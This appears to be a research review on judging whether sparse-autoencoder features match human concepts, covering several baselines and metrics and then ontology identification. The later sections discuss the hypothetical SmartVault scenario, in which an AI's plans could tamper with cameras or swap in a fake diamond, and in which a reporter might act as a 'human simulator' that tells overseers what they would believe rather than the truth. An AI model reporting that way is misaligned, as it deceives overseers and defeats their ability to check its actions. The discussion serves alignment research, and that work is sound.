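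Sets of latents chosen by the pursuit generally matched the concepts better than single latents did, and the scores levelled off at about three latents. Choosing latents by their individual scores did much worse with larger sets, because false alarms accumulated. With ten latents per concept in a Matryoshka SAE for COCO, this method's adjusted score was 0.08 with 256 latents in the dictionary and 0.16 with 2,048, compared with 0.34 and 0.40 for the pursuit.

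When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per bird attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer. They suggest that an SAE has not properly learned an attribute if the attribute needs more than ten latents. This seems right, because a long enough list of narrow latents could cover almost any set of images.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Subtracting the score of an untrained baseline doesn't correct for features that often appear alongside a concept, since a trained latent for tennis would easily predict balls better than random latents do. In one of the SAEs, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had neither a visible ball nor the "sports ball" label.

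To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They gave an image-editing model a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph with the target attribute, and told it to change only that attribute. For COCO, they had it remove one kind of object from a scene, because adding objects often produced implausible images. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

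A matched set of latents should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, is the average response to added attributes minus the average response to removed ones:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose ten pairs change a solid belly to a striped one. If the latents for "striped" switch on in seven pairs and off in one, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.6. If the latents for "solid" switch off in five pairs and never switch on, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.5. The TAPAScore is then 1.1. The maximum score is 2 for birds but 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects. In the tennis example, removing the ball but leaving the court would not affect the latent, so its response would be 0 despite its F1 of 0.84.

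The latents might also react to edits unrelated to their attribute. On average, the sets of latents for attributes that an edit should not have affected changed state in 12 percent of cases for COCO and 21 percent for birds. One case in five is not negligible, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Faulty edits may explain some of the changes. In a blind check, people rejected about 11 percent of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Every COCO pair was checked by hand.

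### Which scores detected an untrained SAE?

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether scores could tell trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both, and the matching scores (before any subtraction) fell clearly. Three older measures did worse:

- The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. It hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained or random ones in either collection.
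- The Feature Monosemanticity Score trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes. It failed on birds but not on COCO.
- CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the model's space stay close together in the SAE's. It fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The CKNNA result is understandable, because random projections tend to preserve distances. It shows that features can preserve the arrangement of images without corresponding to concepts. The first two metrics were designed to score individual latents, so averaging them over a whole SAE may not be a fair test of them.

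### Why larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

Matching and response conflict most clearly for TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird images. Their adjusted matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with dictionary size for all four SAE types, mostly levelling off at 512 to 1,024 latents. TAPAScore then declined for every type except Matryoshka.

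The pattern has exceptions. On bird images with CLIP, BatchTopK SAEs matched best with 512 latents and Matryoshka SAEs with 256, and their response to edits varied with size in a similar way. With DINOv2, response generally declined less, and Matryoshka SAEs for birds responded best at the largest sizes. Across all the SAEs for CLIP, matching and response were positively correlated on birds. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for sets of latents and negative for single latents.

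One possible reason for the conflict is that large dictionaries have room for latents that combine an attribute with a species. Several of these could cover most of the birds with striped breasts in the collection, but none would fire if the editor painted stripes on a species that never has them. Overfitting may also contribute, since two of the SAE types reconstructed bird images worse as their dictionaries grew. It is therefore uncertain whether the same sizes would cause problems in language models, where SAEs train on hundreds of millions of tokens.

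### Do trained SAEs beat partly random ones?

An untrained SAE is an easy opponent. Korznikov and colleagues made harder ones by leaving part of an SAE random and training the rest. They used three versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's decoder direction stays random, and the encoder learns when the latents should fire.
- The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
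- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that make latents fire stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active at a time on average. The probing columns show how accurately one or five latents detect a concept, with chance at 0.50. In the editing test, they transferred latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

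| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen version (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

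Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random versions match fully trained SAEs, so good results on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents are bound to correlate with any concept.

The random versions score uncomfortably close to the fully trained SAE, but calling this a match overstates the result. The headline comparison uses the best random version for each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. Neither version comes close on both tests. Across models, layers and SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons can't show that the versions are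 equal.

The tests are also imprecise. Chanin ran one-latent probing repeatedly on the same SAE and found that two single runs would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although averaging over three runs reduces the noise. With five latents the threshold is only 0.012, and the gap of 0.05 is well above it. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

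### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen result seems the most damaging because it suggests that an SAE needs only slight adjustments to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents could reach a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$.

But "within reach" here means that a latent could point exactly along the concept's direction. Partial alignment is much easier. If $\mathbf{d}_0$ is a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the limit allows the latent to become

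$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a concept while staying within its limit.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the largest possible similarity with such a concept to 0.31, but the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the performance on these tests therefore remains when the decoder has little freedom, which supports the criticism of the tests.

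*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares trained, untrained and soft-frozen dictionaries on a measure based on ablation (removing latents and observing the effect). The trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as the untrained one but only 1.2 times as high as the soft-frozen one, so most of the advantage came from the encoder. However, the paper tested two strengths of soft freezing, and the result depended on which was used.

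In the same experiments, the unrestricted decoder directions moved far from their starting points, to which their median cosine similarity was 0.23 by the end. Korznikov and colleagues had suspected that SAEs hardly change their random initial directions, because similarities in one of their SAEs were still concentrated near 0.8 after a tenth of training. That early check may have been misleading, although the two studies used different setups.

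### Which part of the SAE does a test use?

Chanin took a trained SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so each latent fired at the same times as before but had another latent's output direction. He also made a random SAE with the same average number of active latents.

| Version | Probing, five latents | Automatic descriptions | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
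| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or descriptions, because both tests depend only on when a latent fires. Probing therefore never uses the random decoder in a frozen-decoder SAE, and the SAE's probing score of 0.69 comes from its trained encoder. The score shows that an encoder can learn useful latents alongside a random decoder, not that random latents are almost as good as trained ones.

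The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for a claim that a latent fires on a concept. It fell further behind, scoring 0.73 against 0.85 on five-latent probing, and only about 30 percent of its latents had description scores above 0.7. Both it and Chanin's random SAE still did far better than chance. A reader who saw only the random SAE's score of 0.74 might easily mistake that SAE for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

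Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three partly random versions alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them separately on each test.

### When the model itself is random

All of these controls leave the underlying model intact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The latents had automatic description scores similar to those of latents from trained models. A later version of the work, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found this in many settings across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomizing the weights.

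A language model with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment or geography, but it still gives each word its own vector. An SAE could therefore learn a latent that fires on "Paris". A description of that latent would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned. The same problem occurs in speech, where even an untrained network passed 62 percent of ABX trials.

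This control matters for claims about a model's concepts, but less for uses such as finding out what makes people click on headlines.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What changes | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or pairs | Which latent goes with which concept | Luck in the pairing | Random directions that carry information |
| Untrained SAE | The whole SAE is random | Random directions that carry information | Accompanying features |
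| Partly frozen SAE | Only part of the SAE learns | Success without training the frozen part | Accompanying features |
| Untrained model | The model's weights are random | Features that come from the input alone | Accompanying features |
| Supervised classifier | A classifier learns the concept from labels | Lack of information in the model, if the SAE scores badly | Whether a good match is genuine |
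| Edited pairs | Only the concept changes in the input | Accompanying features that stay in place | Anything else the edit alters |

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control to run, and it set the chance level for Mimi's tokens. If a researcher picked the best of 4,096 latents for a concept, its score should be compared with the best score that any of the 4,096 gets on shuffled labels. In speech, shuffling single frames makes the chance level too low, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Shuffling whole phonemes or recordings would avoid this.

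*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) pairs features from SAEs with different random starting points and tests whether the effects of removing a feature carry over to its partner. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed on new images. When the researchers shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so random pairing can't explain the result. But every SAE in this comparison was trained, so, as the paper points out, shuffling does not isolate the effect of learning the decoder.

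A supervised classifier provides a ceiling for comparison. Klotz and colleagues trained one for each attribute on the original image vectors. For bird images encoded by CLIP, every SAE scored well below these classifiers, so the vectors contained information about the attributes that the matched latents did not capture. If the classifiers had also scored poorly, the image model or the labels might have been at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes this kind of comparison under difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

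A control can also vary the concept. Chanin's synthetic data included concepts too rare for the SAEs to have learned. A test of quality shouldn't give better SAEs higher scores on those concepts. One-latent probing passed, with correlations between score and SAE quality near or below zero. Another test deletes latents and measures the damage to classifiers. At its usual setting, its correlation with SAE quality was 0.42 on the rare concepts but −0.03 on concepts the SAEs should have learned.

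Most of these controls don't rule out that a latent responds to something that accompanies the concept, and the most direct way to test for this is to edit the inputs. When researchers can't edit them, they can look for naturally occurring exceptions, such as tennis scenes without a ball and balls in other sports. In speech, they could record or synthesise the same voice saying "beg" and "bag" to test how a latent responds to the sound. This would complement resynthesis from changed vectors, which tests how a direction affects the sound.

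### Choosing latents on one set of data and scoring them on another

Selecting a latent and scoring it on the same images inflates the score, as in the example of 47 lucky latents. Klotz and colleagues' matching score uses the same labels for both steps. Subtracting the untrained score removes much of this inflation, because the untrained SAE goes through the same selection. The edited images also provide a fairly independent test. Choosing the set on half of the images and calculating F1 on the other half would still be safer.

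A random split removes luck but keeps every correlation in the collection. If all the birds with striped breasts come from a few species, a latent for those species will do equally well on both halves. Leaving out whole species is a harder test. The equivalent for phonemes is testing on new speakers and words, which would expose latents that track a voice or a common word.

Testing on new data also can't remove the advantage of a large dictionary. Probing accuracy is measured on examples that the classifier did not train on, and the random SAEs still scored much better than 0.50. A careful study therefore needs both held-out data and an untrained SAE, because they solve different problems.

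### Wrong and missing labels

Every matching score depends on the labels being right. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the 100 images that show a ball, but the annotators missed 20 of them. Its precision falls to 0.80 and its F1 to 0.89, solely because of the labelling errors. Noisy labels also affect the supervised classifier, so comparing the latent with that classifier is fairer than comparing it with a perfect score.

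Klotz and colleagues found several such problems. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents lacked the label, because the orange was on the birds' undersides. The labels were right, and the latents had captured the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", at least one label was plainly wrong. For "purple underparts", none of the four images showed the attribute, probably because so few birds in the collection have it.

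These cases need different responses, but all of them just lower the score. TAPAScore has the same weakness because it tests the latents that the labels selected. Klotz and colleagues also suspect that some latents without a matching label represent backgrounds or low-level features that matter to the model.

People can recheck the images on which a latent and the labels disagree, which takes much less work than relabelling everything. But if they check only the disagreements, every corrected label will raise the latent's agreement with the labels. They also need to check a sample of the images on which the two agree, because both will be wrong on some of those.

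## What does a match imply for ontology identification?

Ontology identification means finding what in an AI's ontology (the categories and relations in which it represents the world) corresponds to a given human concept. A feature that matches the concept on labelled data is a natural candidate, but the match may fail on cases that people can't label. People can correct a wrong label on a photograph of a bird by looking again, but an AI system can also represent facts that nobody has a way to check, and those are often the facts people would most like to read from its features.

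### An AI guarding a diamond

The standard example of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the report's imagined scenario, a building called the SmartVault is full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from theft. An AI operates the machinery. The AI's main part is a predictor, which takes the video so far from a camera in the building and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly.

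Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan may lead to a video of a safe diamond because it stops the thief, and another because someone has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. People would therefore like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

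However, the predictor may contain nothing that corresponds directly to "the diamond". Christiano and colleagues describe both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. No single variable in the predictor would then match the human one, but a rule could, by searching the points for the diamond and looking up which of the human locations contains it. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning such a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

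*Ontology identification*, an undated page on the forum LessWrong, describes an older version of the problem. A programmer wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI's model treats atoms as basic objects and gives carbon the type number 6, so its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to four others of the same type. If the AI then learns nuclear physics, its new model may have no type-6 objects. A person would redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons, but the page describes finding a general method for doing this as an open problem.

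Forbidding the AI to change its basic objects would not help. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments would then be a universe of classical atoms that contains an enormous computer simulating quantum physics, and it would try to make diamonds in that imaginary universe. A real system would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

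### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator bases its answers on what the predictor's variables imply about the diamond. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the plan, and gives the answers a person would infer from them.

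| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases correctly, and the reporters give the same answers in both. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them.

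Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the two by collecting better labels. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person watching the video, and then label the case. This would catch a reporter that imitates the second person. But a reporter that checks for every trick a human could think of would still pass, and it would miss a trick based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network may uncover some facts with far less computation than scientific work needs. People could also try to adopt the AI's model of the world, but the best model might not include "diamond" or "robber", and then people would not know how to label anything except the video.

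Penalties on the reporter ran into similar trouble. Penalising complexity is meant to rule out a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This can fail because that model has a fixed size, while a direct translator may have to grow with the predictor until it is the more complex of the two. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video, and then answers as if that situation were real.

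These counterexamples show that none of the strategies is guaranteed to work, but not that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any case in which it would fail, however unlikely, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting an AI's knowledge.

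Choosing a latent by its match with labels leaves the same ambiguity. One latent could track the diamond, and another could track whether a viewer would believe it is there. If people can label only the easy cases, both latents would get an F1 of 1.

### The case for shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learning about the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If so, most capable AI systems should have a concept close to "diamond". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to several kinds of evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate concepts before hearing the word. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret. Engineers have also successfully joined parts of different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar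 ways.

Wentworth and Lorell then ask when translation between two ontologies is certain to be possible. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

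The first condition, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. The second, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. For example, temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, because either part is enough to determine it and the parts are otherwise unrelated.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable meets the first condition, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. This is because Bob's variable must contain all the information that the two observations share, and Alice's variable consists entirely of such information. Conversely, a concept of Alice's that is certain to survive translation must be recoverable from each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone, because Bob could use either one as his hidden variable. These results hold approximately when the conditions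 hold approximately.

The SmartVault may not meet the conditions for this guarantee. Suppose two cameras film the pedestal, which holds the real diamond 90 percent of the time, a perfect fake 5 percent of the time and nothing 5 percent of the time. The variable "something here looks like a diamond" is a natural latent, because either camera reveals it. "The real diamond is here" is not a natural latent, because looking at either camera only reduces the uncertainty about it from 0.47 bits to 0.28 bits. The guarantee therefore covers the concept that a human simulator would use rather than the one the owner cares about. Adding observations that a fake would fail, such as a laboratory test, would help if nobody could tamper with those too.

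The other assumptions are also demanding. The predictor can foresee the results of plans that people can't follow, so its predictions are not identical to theirs. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists. It doesn't supply the translation or limit its complexity.

Phonemes probably fail the conditions too, at least if the two observations are the first and second halves of a sound. The silences at the start of a /t/ and a /p/ are very similar, so the first half alone may not identify the phoneme. The halves also share the speaker's voice, which the phoneme doesn't account for. Yet HuBERT's units carry roughly two thirds of the information about the phone. Concepts can therefore partly carry over even when the conditions that would guarantee it don't hold.

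Evidence that networks converge is weaker for individual features than for whole representations, because even two SAEs trained on the same language model can differ in most of their features.

### The case against relying on it

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns data generated by several independent factors. Suppose images of an object depend on its size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, and that both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define

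$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each one mixes size with brightness. Since anyone can recover size and brightness from them, they generate exactly the same images. The images alone therefore give a system no basis for preferring one pair to the other. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many alternatives mix every factor into every variable and leave the data unchanged.

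The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

Despite the theorem, the task may still be possible in practice, as Locatello and colleagues point out, because real data may have structure, such as sparsity, that a method can exploit. If usually only one of two factors is active, both of the mixed variables will usually be active, so a method that favors few active variables would select the original pair. But this helps only if the human concepts are the sparse ones. In feature absorption, favoring few active variables produces a latent for "starts with S, except for snake".

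The theorem also applies only to learning without labels, while people can label many cases of "the diamond is in the vault". Those labels would rule out most of the mixtures. They would not separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because the two agree on every case that people can label.

An AI might also use concepts that humans lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term predictions using principles about memes and sociology, without representing what any individual person wants or believes. They worry most about messy differences between an AI's concepts and ours that don't correspond to a higher or lower level of description, or to anything people would recognise as an abstraction. These examples are hypothetical, although Christiano and colleagues note that language models contain many computations nobody can yet interpret.

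SAE discoveries are not good evidence either way. The unforeseen concepts Peng and colleagues have in mind, such as "surprise" as a predictor of clicks, may be ones the researcher understands well. Automated descriptions also use ordinary language, so a latent for a concept that humans lack would probably get a poor description and look like noise.

People may still be able to find a familiar concept in an AI that uses an unfamiliar one. For example, an AI that reasons about memes could have enough information to work out what one person believes. But the translation would be more complicated, so training would be more likely to find a human simulator instead.

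### Can anyone automate the search?

An argument published in 2022 holds that automating ontology identification with a safety guarantee is probably impossible. It begins by supposing that someone has succeeded. Their method takes a yes-or-no question with an objective answer, a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases, and a predictor that computes the necessary information. It returns a reporter that meets two requirements:

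- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Any new "yes" must be correct, so we can add its case to the easy set and run the method again. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly. A few labelled examples from an ordinary vault would then be enough to determine what "the diamond is in the vault" means in any situation, even a very strange one.

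This seems too good to be true, because people extend their concepts to new situations partly according to what they want. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would all work, but it would starve on any food found on Earth. Most people wouldn't call that dog healthy, yet few would object to a mirror-image diamond. A reporter that handles both cases correctly must reflect what people value in dogs and diamonds, even though its training labels covered only plain facts.

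One of several replies from critics is that a method can keep improving forever and still fall far short of solving every case. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short, simple essays. A method could improve by deleting one blank space from the end of an essay and trying again. Each round would solve a few more cases, but the process would only produce a classifier that ignores trailing spaces.

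A second reply is that the argument depends mostly on its assumption about predictors. To assume that a suitable predictor exists for every larger set of cases, including ones where the question has become unclear, is already to assume that the information about human values is there to find.

Others object to the argument's demand for certainty. If the reporter is only 99 percent sure of a new case, treating its answer as a fact adds no information and lets mistakes build up. A reporter that is wrong once in 1,024 cases would make about 512 mistakes in 524,288 cases. In defence of the argument, repeated rounds might be steps in working out what the original labels already imply, and it's unclear how much they imply.

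The reporter could also answer "ambiguous" when a concept stops applying, and the AI could avoid plans that lead to such cases. But recognising such cases may require knowledge of values too. For example, rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is fatal, although both are simple geometric changes.

The first two replies are enough to block the derivation, and its proponents acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They also accept that people could still identify concepts by studying a model piece by piece. The dog example still shows that a concept can have several reasonable extensions that all fit the labelled cases. This applies more to "healthy" than to the SmartVault, because Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with clear answers, and a stolen diamond is clearly not in the vault.

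### Concepts spread over several features

The inferences from speech to ontology identification in the rest of this discussion are extrapolations, except where a named source makes them.

Phonemes often correspond to groups of units, so failing to find a single latent for "diamond" would be weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Christiano and colleagues already make this point with their variables for points in space. The speech results add evidence that real trained networks represent some concepts with groups of units.

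The kind of rule matters as well. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function $\Psi$ that turns one set of feature values, $\hat{\lambda}$, into another, $\lambda$:

$$\Psi(\hat{\lambda}(x))=\lambda(x)$$

for every input $x$. Grouping k-means units is a translation of this kind. If one unit contains aspirated /t/ and another contains unaspirated /t/, adding their yes-or-no values gives a value for /t/. But no linear function can combine separate latents for "stripes" and "belly" into "striped belly". Its value would have to be 0 when either latent is active alone, which forces both weights to be 0, and then it can't be 1 when both are active. A diamond made of carbon atoms bonded to four others also needs a rule about how its parts relate.

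The comparison is weakest on the size of the rule. A table that assigns 256 units to 40 phonemes takes fewer than 1,400 bits to specify, and researchers have hundreds of thousands of labelled frames to fit it. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 47 trillion possible sets of three, and more complicated rules add to that number. With so many possible rules, some will fit the labels by chance. Phonemes are also categories of sound, so most of the evidence for them is in the recording, whereas a video may contain no evidence about whether a diamond is real.

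### Discrimination without categories

Schatz and colleagues' models could tell English /r/ from /l/ without having a unit for either. Similarly, the SmartVault's predictor might represent a real diamond and a fake differently in every matched pair of scenes but have no feature that marks real diamonds in all scenes. The ontology identification sources used here do not draw this inference, but it follows from how the ABX test usually keeps the context the same.

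If engineers want to connect something such as an alarm to one feature, that feature has to work in more than one setting. A latent that separates real diamonds from fakes in one room could fail in another with different lighting. Researchers should therefore vary the scene, as a stricter ABX test varies the neighbouring sounds.

The inference is weaker for a reporter. A direct translator can build a category from information spread across many of the predictor's variables, so the predictor doesn't need to have one ready-made. Good discrimination is encouraging for eliciting knowledge because it shows that the predictor contains information about the relevant difference.

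### Cases that nobody can label

Christiano and colleagues infer that success on labelled cases is weak evidence of success on the rest. Speech has milder examples of the same failure, such as units that match English perfectly but miss a distinction used in Thai.

More labels of the same kind would not show whether a latent is right about fakes that people can't detect. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 0.3 percent. That limit doesn't apply to perfect fakes if the sample couldn't include any with correct labels. Editing the input helps when people know what the edit changed, as when someone secretly swaps the diamond in a test vault, but it can't produce tricks that people don't understand.

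The comparison with speech fails here. Linguists can eventually label Thai, so they can discover the failure. More fundamentally, phonemes exist because speakers of a language treat certain sounds as the same or different, so a competent listener's report is close to the right answer, and a human simulator for phonemes would be nearly correct by definition. The tap in "latter" and "ladder" is a partial exception, since a transcript records which word the speaker meant even if listeners can't hear the difference. For the diamond, what people would report can be completely wrong. A high PNMI therefore gives no evidence about whether a feature follows the truth when human judgment fails.

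### Whose categories count

A score for "harm" may depend on who supplied the labels, just as a match with phonemes depends on the language and the chosen inventory. Suppose one community labels 100 of 1,000 messages as harmful, and another labels the same 100 and 50 more. A latent that is active on only the 100 messages both communities labeled harmful has an F1 of 1 against the first community's labels and 0.80 against the second's, but neither score shows which community is right.

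The comparison with phonemes is an extrapolation, but *ontology identification* contains a related argument about values. After learning about neutrons, a diamond-making AI would have to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. People face a similar decision about whether a chimpanzee is a person. They may agree about its brain and abilities but still disagree about how much to care about it. Redefining a concept in terms of its parts can therefore settle a moral question without anyone noticing.

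Phonemes are a poor guide to how people should resolve such disagreements. English and Thai speakers group [p] and [pʰ] differently, and neither group is mistaken, because each convention works for its own language. Communities that disagree about harm often think the others are wrong, and an AI that affects more than one of them can't simply switch conventions as it might switch languages. The meaning of "diamond" depends much less on the community. People can choose whether the word covers synthetic stones, but once they have chosen, whether the vault contains a diamond depends only on what is in the vault. Collecting labels from more communities could therefore improve a test for harm, but it wouldn't help identify a fake diamond that nobody can tell from a real one.
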